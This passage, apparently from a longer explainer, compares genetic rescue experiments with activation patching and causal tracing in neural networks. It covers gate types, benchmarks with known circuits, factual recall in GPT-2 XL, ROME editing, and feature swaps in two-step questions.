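|---|---|---|---|---|
| C reads only b: y = 3b | 21 | 3 | 21 | 100% |
| C also adds a: y = 3b + a | 27 | 3 | 21 | 75% |
| C subtracts a: y = 3b − a | 15 | 3 | 21 | 150% |
| B reads x instead of a: b = x + 4, y = 3b + a | 27 | 21 | 21 | 0% |
| C multiplies: y = a × b | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, A reaches C by two routes. Ablating A lowers y by 24 points, 18 through b and 6 through the direct route to C. Supplying b restores the 18 points, or 75% of the loss. Path patching can check the other 25%, since setting a to zero only in the input to C lowers y by 6 points, from 27 to 21.

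The recovery would still be 75% if the experimenter replaced a with a different value instead of zero. With 4, for example, y would fall to 19 and supplying b would raise it to 25, a recovery of 6 out of 8. The fraction stays the same because the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. In a network with nonlinear steps, the recovery fraction can change with the replacement value.

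The third row shows how a recovery fraction can exceed 100%. A raises the score through b and lowers it through the direct route, and the supplement restores only the helpful route. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same difficulty in real models, where some attention heads consistently reduce performance. An experimenter who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem to have recovered the whole behaviour.

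The last two rows both give 0%, even though B does not use A in the fourth row and depends on it completely in the fifth. In the fifth row, supplying b cannot help because C multiplies it by a, which is still zero. Multiplication of this kind is common in transformers, since an attention head multiplies the vectors it collects by weights it computes from other vectors. So a failed rescue does not show that two components are independent.

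The experimenter can tell these two networks apart by reading b directly. When A is ablated, b stays at 7 in the fourth row and falls to 1 in the fifth. Tatum and Beadle could rarely make this kind of measurement, but in a network every intermediate value can be read without extra work. Reading b shows whether B depends on A, and the rescue shows how much of A's effect on the answer passes through b.

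### A backup that hides the loss

Suppose the original chain, y = 3b, has a fourth component, D, which computes a + 1 only when b is missing. C then uses D's output in place of b. If the experimenter ablates B, D produces 7 and y stays at 21. If they ablate D, B computes b as usual and y is still 21. Neither ablation changes y, so the recovery fraction for each would be zero divided by zero.

Ablating B and D together lowers y to 0. Supplying b then restores y to 21, while supplying a leaves it at 0, so b comes after a, as before. The experimenter can still recover the order, but only by thinking to disable both components at once.

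Adding the backup doesn't change A's row in the table. Ablating A makes b equal 1, so b is not missing and D stays off. The answer falls to 3, and supplying b returns it to 21. The experimenter would therefore find that everything A contributes passes through b, but also that the network seems not to need the component that makes b. The same problem arises in moulds with a second route to the same compound and in transformers with backup heads.

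Testing every pair of attention heads is possible in a small model. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 heads, which makes 10,296 pairs. But a function with two backups requires ablating three heads at once, and as more heads are ablated together, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

B and its backup form an OR gate, in which either input is enough. An AND gate needs both inputs. These are the two cases in which noising and denoising disagree. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately to a sum. In the network above, y = 3b + a is an ADDER.

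Chen and colleagues built a transformer with one layer and two attention heads to show all three gates. Each head outputs a constant, or zero when corrupted. In the AND and OR gates both heads output 1, and in the ADDER gate the second outputs 1.5. The model then applies a nonlinear function to the sum s of the two outputs. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

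| Gate | Formula | Both heads clean | Only head 1 clean | Only head 2 clean | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(s − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(s) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising one head lowers the AND output from 1 to 0 and the ADDER output from 2.5 to 1 or 1.5, so noising finds both heads in these gates. It finds neither head in the OR gate, because the output stays at 1. Denoising one head raises the OR output from 0 to 1 and also raises the ADDER output, but the AND output stays at 0 because the other head is still corrupted.

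The same numbers show how the effects of two ablations combine. If we measure each effect as a loss, epistasis is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses. In the AND gate, corrupting either head causes a loss of 1 and corrupting both also causes a loss of 1, so epistasis is −1. In the OR gate, corrupting either head alone causes no loss and corrupting both causes a loss of 1, so epistasis is +1. In the ADDER gate, the separate losses of 1 and 1.5 add up to the joint loss of 2.5, so epistasis is 0.

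Automatic search methods have the same blind spots. ACDC, for example, removes connections one at a time and restores a connection only if removing it changed the output substantially. In an OR gate, removing the first input has no effect, so ACDC leaves it out. Removing the second then breaks the gate, so ACDC keeps it. ACDC finds only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the search order. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster but misses both inputs, because it estimates the effect of each connection while the others stay intact. It makes these estimates from gradients, which measure how quickly the output responds to a small change.

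Chen and colleagues propose running every search in both directions, noising and denoising. They classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. These labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections are found only by noising and are mislabeled AND. They compared a 100-connection noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 connections, and found the labels acceptable when the two circuits were about the same size.

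They then tested the labels on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should continue with "Mary". For each component that receives several connections, they removed one or two of them and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing a second AND connection added little to the damage from the first. Removing a single OR connection did little damage. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The labels therefore predicted how connections behave together, at least on this task.

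The labels also matched earlier work on what each attention head does. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

Searching in both directions also made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds. One method, EdgePruning, learns which connections to keep by gradually adjusting a weight on each. Its 100-connection circuits for the Mary and John task differed from one another by about eight more connections with noising alone than with both directions.

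Removing the circuits found in both directions damaged GPT-2 small more than removing those found by noising alone, which suggests that the circuits found in both directions left out less of the mechanism. But when Chen and colleagues kept only the circuit and corrupted everything else, both kinds reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. The researchers therefore describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

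A gate label describes how several inputs combine at one component, but not the order of those inputs, since one input to an ADDER may depend on another. In y = 3b + a, C adds two inputs, and B computes one of them from the other.

### Why restoring the whole state proves nothing about the steps

Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". The experimenter uses random words as the corrupted prompt.

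Noising shows that the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary, whereas denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the head's output alone fails because the model still lacks "Peace", but restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize". That activation comes from a run in which every earlier component worked, so it already includes the effect of the head's output. A late supplement can therefore replace the effect of any earlier component that acts through it.

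The most extreme rescue restores everything the network has computed up to some layer. In the network with y = 3b + a, the whole state just before C consists of a and b. Supplying both after ablating either A or B restores the original output, 27. It would restore the original output whatever formula C used.

In a transformer, the corresponding state is the whole residual stream after a given layer. Restoring it reverses the effect of any ablation up to that layer, but not of an ablation in a later layer, which leaves the earlier state unchanged on the same prompt.

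A rescue table could have one row for each ablated layer and one column for the whole state after each layer. Every cell on or after the diagonal would show 100%, and every cell before it would show 0%. This is the same staircase as in the arginine table, but here it would only reproduce the order of the layers. It would appear for any transformer, even an untrained one with random weights, provided each ablation changed the output.

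Feeding citrulline to a mould is different because it adds one compound and doesn't replace anything else in the cell. If the mutant also lacked something it needed for growth that was unrelated to arginine, citrulline would not restore its growth. The comparable step in a network would be to restore one component's output, the vector at one position, or one quantity within a vector.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

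Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what disabling parts reveals about a much larger system that engineers already understand. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the processor of an early Atari games console, a close relative of the MOS 6502 chip in the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate every transistor.

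Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and, for each one, started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a lesion as causing a loss of function if the processor failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

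The 186 transistors that mattered to only one game implement simple operations, such as parts of a circuit that adds numbers, and have no special connection to any game. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". The set that seems specific to Donkey Kong would probably not generalise to games outside the three tested.

The failures of the 1,560 transistors that stopped every game don't show the order in which those transistors contribute to the computation, just as growth on minimal medium alone could not order the arginine mutants. Jonas and Kording did not try to rescue any lesion. A comparable supplement would be the correct contents of a register, a small store that holds numbers between operations. If restoring a register brought back the game despite a damaged adder, this would suggest that the game needed the adder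 to produce the number in that register.

The processor would be a difficult case even with supplements, because it carries out instructions one after another and uses the same adder for many unrelated purposes. One damaged transistor can corrupt many steps, and correcting a single value would repair only one of them. A transformer is more like a metabolic pathway in this respect, because each component runs only once at each token position.

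Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by forcing it permanently on, which can send a wrong signal as well as stop a correct one. A game could then fail because the damaged transistor disrupted other parts, much as the yeast mutant without *GAL7* grows badly because it accumulates a toxic compound. The scoring was also coarse, since a transistor needed only after the first frame would count as having no effect.

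Jonas and Kording also tried to infer the flow of information without intervening, by checking whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict later activity in another. The method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

They suggest that an experimenter would learn more from lesions if he or she could control exactly which instructions the processor ran, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. It would also have helped them to know that processors contain adders, because they could have looked for one. Beadle and Tatum had both advantages, since they tested one nutritional requirement at a time and started from known reactions.

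### Transformers trained to contain a known circuit

For natural language models, researchers usually judge a search method by whether it finds a circuit that people have already proposed, but that circuit may be wrong. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that some components of GPT-2 small outside the accepted circuit for the Mary and John task had larger effects than some inside it. When a method's result differs from the proposed circuit, no one can tell which is wrong without knowing the true wiring.

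One solution is to build the wiring by hand. The tool Tracr compiles short programs directly into transformer weights, but most of these weights are zero, and the networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to follow specified circuits, 85 taken from Tracr programs and one based on a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary and John task.

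Their training method assigns each step of the program to a part of the transformer. It then replaces a step's value with its value on another input, makes the same swap in the assigned part, and penalises the transformer if its output then differs from the program's. The unassigned parts could still do some of the computation, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped values in those parts and penalised any change in the output. They trained the 16 main models until both tests succeeded on every validation example.

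These models are a favourable setting for patching because the training discourages backups and confines each step to an assigned part. They are also small, and each runs only one algorithm. Gupta and colleagues regard them as a minimum test because a method that cannot find the circuit here is unlikely to find one in a large language model.

The models can also be used to check the choice of replacement value. In one model, replacing a circuit component's output with its value on another input changed the answer every time. Replacing it with its average changed the answer 22% of the time, and replacing it with zero never did. In another model, replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit had no effect with the first two values, but setting them to zero changed the output in 75% of cases for the median component. The training allows these components to add a constant to the output,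 and zero ablation removes it. Gupta and colleagues note that the circuits might also be slightly wrong, but a rescue table based on zero ablation could still start with blocks in the wrong places.

In a comparison of five search methods on the 16 main models, ACDC recovered the known connections significantly better than plain EAP and two methods that learn which parts to keep. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs or two sets of activations, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Plain EAP may have done poorly because training left the models with very small gradients.

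In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another model of this kind for the Mary and John task and tested more methods on it. Each method gives every connection a score, and the benchmark measures how often a connection inside the known circuit scores higher than one outside it. A perfect method would get 1, and guessing should give about 0.5.

| Method | Basis of the score | Result |
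|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | Gradients averaged between two sets of activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean ablation | Gradient estimate, with average values as replacements | 0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | A learned choice of which connections to keep | 0.74 |
| EAP, other input | Gradient estimate, with values from another prompt | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Gradients averaged between two inputs | 0.71 |
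| Random scores | None | 0.44 |
| Node attribution patching | Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | A separate patch for every connection | 0.28 |

Exact edge patching measures the effect that the EAP methods only estimate, yet it ranked the true connections worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. They also point out that patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when several change together. ACDC also runs real patches, but it keeps its earlier removals in place as it searches, and it did well in the test by Gupta and colleagues. The two tests used different models, so comparing them does not settle why exact edge patching did poorly.

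Exact patching performed much better on GPT-2 small, where Mueller and colleagues could only test how well a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. They took the circuit's score with everything else ablated, subtracted the score with all components ablated, and divided by the difference between the full model's score and that baseline. This measure has the same form as the recovery fraction. By this measure, exact patching found the circuits closest to the full model on the Mary and John task. A method can therefore find connections that reproduce an answer in one model and fail to identify the known wiring in another. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain because the comparison included only one model with known wiring.

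Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight new methods from three teams. Several reproduced the behaviour of natural models better than earlier methods had, but the paper gives no scores for any of the eight on the model with known wiring, so 0.81 is still the highest score there. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses the specified InterpBench circuits to study how researchers should choose between the circuits that different methods propose.

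Both benchmarks measure how well methods find connections, but neither tests whether supplying an intermediate can make up for an ablated component. Their models would suit such a test because the circuit behind each one specifies which steps use the results of which others. An experimenter could fill in the rescue table and compare the inferred order with the true one.

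## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL: restoring states after the input is corrupted

Nobody knows the true circuits inside a language model trained on ordinary text, so the results of a rescue experiment on such a model can't be checked against a known answer. In the best-known early example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states that let GPT-2 XL complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". With 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, the model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the procedure, called causal tracing.

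### Three runs on a thousand facts

Causal tracing runs the model on the same prompt three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt as written, and the experimenter saves its internal states.
2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle". The model loses some of the information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
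3. **Restored run.** The experimenter adds the noise again but overwrites the residual stream at one token position and one layer with its clean value. Later layers then compute as usual.

The score is the probability of the correct next word, written P:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The recovery fraction is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. None of the runs disables a component, so adding noise is more like withholding biotin from a normal mould than like mutating it.

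Meng and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. For each prompt, they drew ten samples of noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. They repeated the restored run for every position and layer.

Restoring states had a strong effect in two places. One, which Meng and colleagues call the late site, was the last token of the prompt, in the final layers. This was unsurprising because the model computes its next word from that position. The other, which they call the early site, was the last token of the subject, around layer 15. They had not expected a strong effect so long before the model has to produce the answer.

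They also restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct word by up to 6.6 percentage points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

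### What the 19.5% measures

| Condition | Average probability of the correct word | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 27.0% | 100% |
| Corrupted | 8.47% | 0% |
| Best single state at the last subject token, chosen for each fact | 19.5% | 60% |
| State at the last subject token, layer 15 for every fact | 15.0% | 35% |
| Ten MLP layers at the last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 15.0% | 35% |
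| Ten attention layers at the last prompt token, centred on layer 32 | 16.5% | 43% |

The last column divides the average gain by the average loss, which can differ from the average of the recovery fractions for individual facts.

For each fact, Meng and colleagues found the layer at which restoring the last subject token's state raised the probability of the correct answer most. The 19.5% is the average of the resulting probabilities, not the share of facts that the model got right again. The gain over the corrupted run is 11 points.

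Choosing the best of 48 layers separately for each fact also raises the average, because the highest result is often partly due to chance. Restoring the state at layer 15 for every fact raises the probability to only 15.0%, a gain of 6.5 points. The paper's main text gives a different gain for the same layer, 8.7 points.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) guards against this kind of selection by using one set of facts to choose layers and another to test them. It studies models in which each layer sends a token to a few of many alternative MLPs. It calls the gain in logit difference a "rescue score", although here too the rescue is from a corrupted input.

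### A supplement followed by a block

Restoring a state can show that the state is enough to improve the answer, but not how later layers use it. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. This prevented the later MLPs from responding to the restored state, which could still affect the answer through the residual stream and through attention heads at later positions. In a separate test, they held the attention outputs at the subject's position instead.

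| Clean state restored at | Later MLP outputs held at corrupted values | Later attention outputs held at corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest layers | Effect disappears | No comparable loss |
| Higher layers | Effect mostly remains | No comparable loss |

This severed-path experiment is the part of the work that most closely resembles the ordering of the arginine steps. A mould that cannot convert ornithine to citrulline will grow if given citrulline but not if given ornithine. Similarly, when the middle MLPs are blocked, restoring a clean state from the lowest layers does not help, but restoring one from a higher layer does, because it already contains what those MLPs would have added.

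The results support this order:

1. The low layers build a representation of the subject at its last token.
2. Middle-layer MLPs at that token use it to add information about the subject.
3. Attention in higher layers carries that information to the end of the prompt.
4. The model produces the answer.

The architecture guarantees that a layer 5 state comes before a layer 17 MLP. The experiment also shows that the early state affects the answer mainly through those MLPs. The evidence for the third step is weaker because it comes from the large effect of restoring attention at the last position rather than from severing a path.

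The difference between the ordinary and severed runs must eventually vanish as the restored layer gets higher, because fewer MLPs remain to be blocked. Fewer attention modules remain too, but blocking them produced no such difference in the lower layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the test on GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They found that the MLP difference shrank after layer 8, so they took the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 as the critical ones.

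The blocked MLPs also keep adding outputs computed from a noisy subject to a residual stream that now holds a clean one. Some of the lost effect could come from these misleading outputs. Replacing the MLP outputs with their averages would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment also does not establish an order among the middle MLPs. Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed that the arrangement of these layers has no special importance, and that any one of them could store a given fact equally well. If so, the layers work more like the inputs to an ADDER gate than like a series of reactions.

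### Noise, swaps and scores

When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise to one standard deviation of the embeddings, the corrupted run differed so little from the clean run that they could hardly measure any recovery. Two other kinds of noise, one uniform and one matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, gave smaller but still usable effects. To check whether the early site was simply the last corrupted token, they also corrupted the token after the subject, and the last subject token still had a strong effect.

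Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the type of corruption instead of its size. They replaced the subject with a similar one, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", and compared this with noise on 145 pairs of prompts. When they restored five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

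They suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training and so disrupts more than the information about the subject. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task. Restoring the outputs of one group of attention heads gave a recovery fraction of 1.04 after a name swap but only 0.49 after noise. A failed rescue from noise may therefore mean that the noise also damaged something else.

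This does not show that the peak in GPT-2 XL is an artifact, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that it is. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than adding noise did. A swap also preserves whatever the two subjects have in common, so the patch has less to restore.

The choice of score affects the early site even more directly. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLP layers at the last subject token and divided that sum by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens.

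| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise corrupted the input and logit difference measured the effect, restoring states at the last subject token mattered *less* than restoring them at the middle ones. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that make the correct answer less likely. If noise or a swap has already driven the probability close to zero, restoring such a component cannot lower it much further.

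Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak. Windows of three, five and ten MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers individually. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring the whole window may keep corrupted information out. Either way, the effect is a property of the whole window rather than of its central layer.

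*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the noise with a constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible. It reports that this locates the relevant components more precisely, which could reduce the need for windows.

### Facts that do not follow the average

Some of the individual traces that Meng and colleagues published differ considerably from the average. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it is "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it is "Madame". In another trace, no part of the subject's name is decisive, and the model's prediction that a person played the piano seems to come from the word "performing" in the prompt.

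The two-site pattern is an average over facts that the model may retrieve in different ways. Similarly, a growth table that averaged several mutant strains could show a pattern that no single strain had. The "Madame" case also suggests that the model guesses some correct answers from a title or phrase, and that in those cases there is no stored fact about the person to locate.

The peak layer also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third wording. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. If the peak marked where a fact is stored, rewording the prompt should not move it by several layers.

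Rules show a similar spread. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J as formulas, verbal descriptions and particular instances. The effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for instances, but were still strongest at the last subject token.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit a fact

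Meng, Bau and colleagues went further than locating a state. They proposed that the middle MLPs store facts, and tested this by rewriting one. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's second matrix W as a memory that turns keys (vectors that identify subjects) into values (vectors that carry facts about them). It looks for a new matrix Ŵ that does the following:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

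K and V hold the existing keys and values, k\* is the key for the Space Needle, and v\* is a value that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris". The edit inserts one new association and disturbs the others as little as possible.

ROME, applied at layer 18, produced the requested answer for 99.8% of 10,000 facts. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did so for 99.6%, so changing an answer successfully is weak evidence of where the old one was stored. The stronger evidence for ROME was that its edits also changed the answers to reworded prompts, but not the answers about similar subjects.

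Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit. They computed the recovery fraction at each layer for 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many facts, it peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit. They then edited each fact at several layers and compared the results with the traces.

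| Used to predict the success of a ROME edit | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer alone | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was larger, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues found the same with fine-tuning, where the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance and tracing added 0.2 points. The result also held for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

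They next changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In the closest version, they trained the weights so that the model gave the true answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing then added at most 3.2 points, its best result, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

Restoring a state can bring back the correct answer even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Causal tracing adds noise to the input but leaves every weight intact, so the corrupted model has not lost the fact. The restored vector might already carry "Seattle", or it might carry only "Space Needle" and leave later MLPs to supply the city. Either would bring the answer back. Similarly, a mutant's growth on citrulline doesn't show where in the cell the enzyme that makes citrulline is.

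The severed-path test narrows down where the model retrieves a fact by showing that the effect of restoring early states depends on later MLPs. But even knowing where retrieval normally happens would not settle where to edit the fact, because a new value written at one layer may override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues sum up this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

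They also see a difficulty with it, since later layers should depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Both teams cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Zhao and colleagues on this point. Meng and colleagues cite it as showing that layers can change places with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite it as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing drew attention to MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But they object to using a fact's trace to choose which layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) also supports their objection, reporting that most facts share the same best layer for editing and that existing methods of choosing layers fail to find it.

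### Later tests of the two sites

Meng, Bau and colleagues found similar sites in four other GPT-style models, from GPT-2 Medium to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the peak layers differed. Training can move the peak even within one architecture. *Moir* (2026) reports that the peak in Qwen3 shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after training to follow instructions.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, which repeated the restoration and severing experiments on 17 models with 100 facts each. In GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs had the largest effects at the last subject token, and severing them removed much of the recovery. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had the largest effects, but severing it changed little.

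Choe and colleagues attribute this result to the severing method, which they say does not suppress attention enough. They instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were related to the subject. This knockout test also indicated that early attention matters in the Qwen-based models. Another possible explanation is that several attention layers act as an OR gate, which would still work with one layer severed but not with five removed together.

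The most demanding test of the early site comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026), which studied models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. In GPT-2 XL, the last subject token might matter only because it is the first position at which the model has the whole name. In a masked diffusion model, every position has access to the whole name from the start.

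Park and Jo compared two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary language models of similar size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. All four had the same two sites, with MLPs dominant at the early one and attention at the late one. Dream may have inherited this pattern, because its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights. LLaDA is better evidence because its developers trained it from scratch. In Qwen2.5, attention also had some effect at the early site, though less than the MLPs did. This only partly agrees with Choe and colleagues, who tested a smaller Qwen2.5 model.

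The early site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Facts that a model gives with high confidence tend to have sharper traces, so Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen2.5's.

Park and Jo also tested the site by ablation. They left the prompt clean, set ten neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token to zero, and measured how far the score of the correct answer fell. The layers where zeroing did the most damage were largely those that tracing had picked out, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. Ablation and input corruption therefore both support the early site. But Park and Jo did not supply a clean intermediate to a model with its MLPs disabled, which a cell of a rescue table requires.

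Tracing predicted which layers could be edited successfully in LLaDA but not in Dream. Its rank correlation with editing success across layers was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream, where edits succeeded over a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by trying them.

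## Two-step questions: which intermediate fact comes first

A question that needs two facts has an intermediate step that we can name. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. If a language model takes the same route, Texas is an intermediate like ornithine in arginine synthesis, and an experimenter can remove, supply or replace it. But the model may instead have learned from its training text to go straight from Dallas to Austin.

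### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes this prompt. They first had to find where the model represents Texas. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, so instead of searching single neurons, the researchers trained a replacement model that uses 30 million learned features in place of the MLP neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs, and they labelled features from the texts that activate them.

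They then drew an attribution graph for the prompt, which links the active features by their estimated effects on one another. They pruned the weak links and grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, a group for Dallas activates a group for Texas. Separately, a group for the word "capital" activates a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. This capital-naming group and the Texas group together promote "Austin".

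The replacement model only approximates the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values, which is more drastic than removing them. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

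For the substitution test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to places that are not US states also worked, though some required the new features to be activated more strongly.

Inhibiting Dallas shows that Texas depends on Dallas, and the swap shows that the answer depends on which state the model represents. Neither test shows whether Texas comes before or after "say a capital", because the two are on separate branches that join at the answer. This is more like thiamin synthesis than the single chain that produces arginine, so supplying Texas should not repair a model that no longer represents the word "capital".

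The swap also differs from a rescue, because Lindsey and colleagues replaced one intermediate with another and the answer changed to match. In a rescue, they would inhibit Dallas, supply Texas and check whether "Austin" returned. The swap shows that the model can use a state to find a capital, but not that it always does so. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut.

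"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so the Dallas result shows that a model can work in two steps but doesn't measure how often it does.

### How often a swap works, and when

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 50 two-step questions. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. On average over a thousand texts, moving the residual stream in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later in the text. To swap two concepts, they exchange the amounts of the two directions in the stream and leave the rest unchanged.

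For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across the 50 questions, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the answer matching the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

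The failures do not show that the model skipped the intermediate fact. The lens may sometimes have missed part of the model's representation, since swaps in a related test failed mostly where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

The successful swaps could also have changed the answer without any second step, if the direction for "spider" contained a little of "8" and the one for "ant" a little of "6". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping either the intermediates or the answers at different depths. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. If it had worked only because the intermediate directions contained the answers, it should have taken effect at the same depth as the answer swap.

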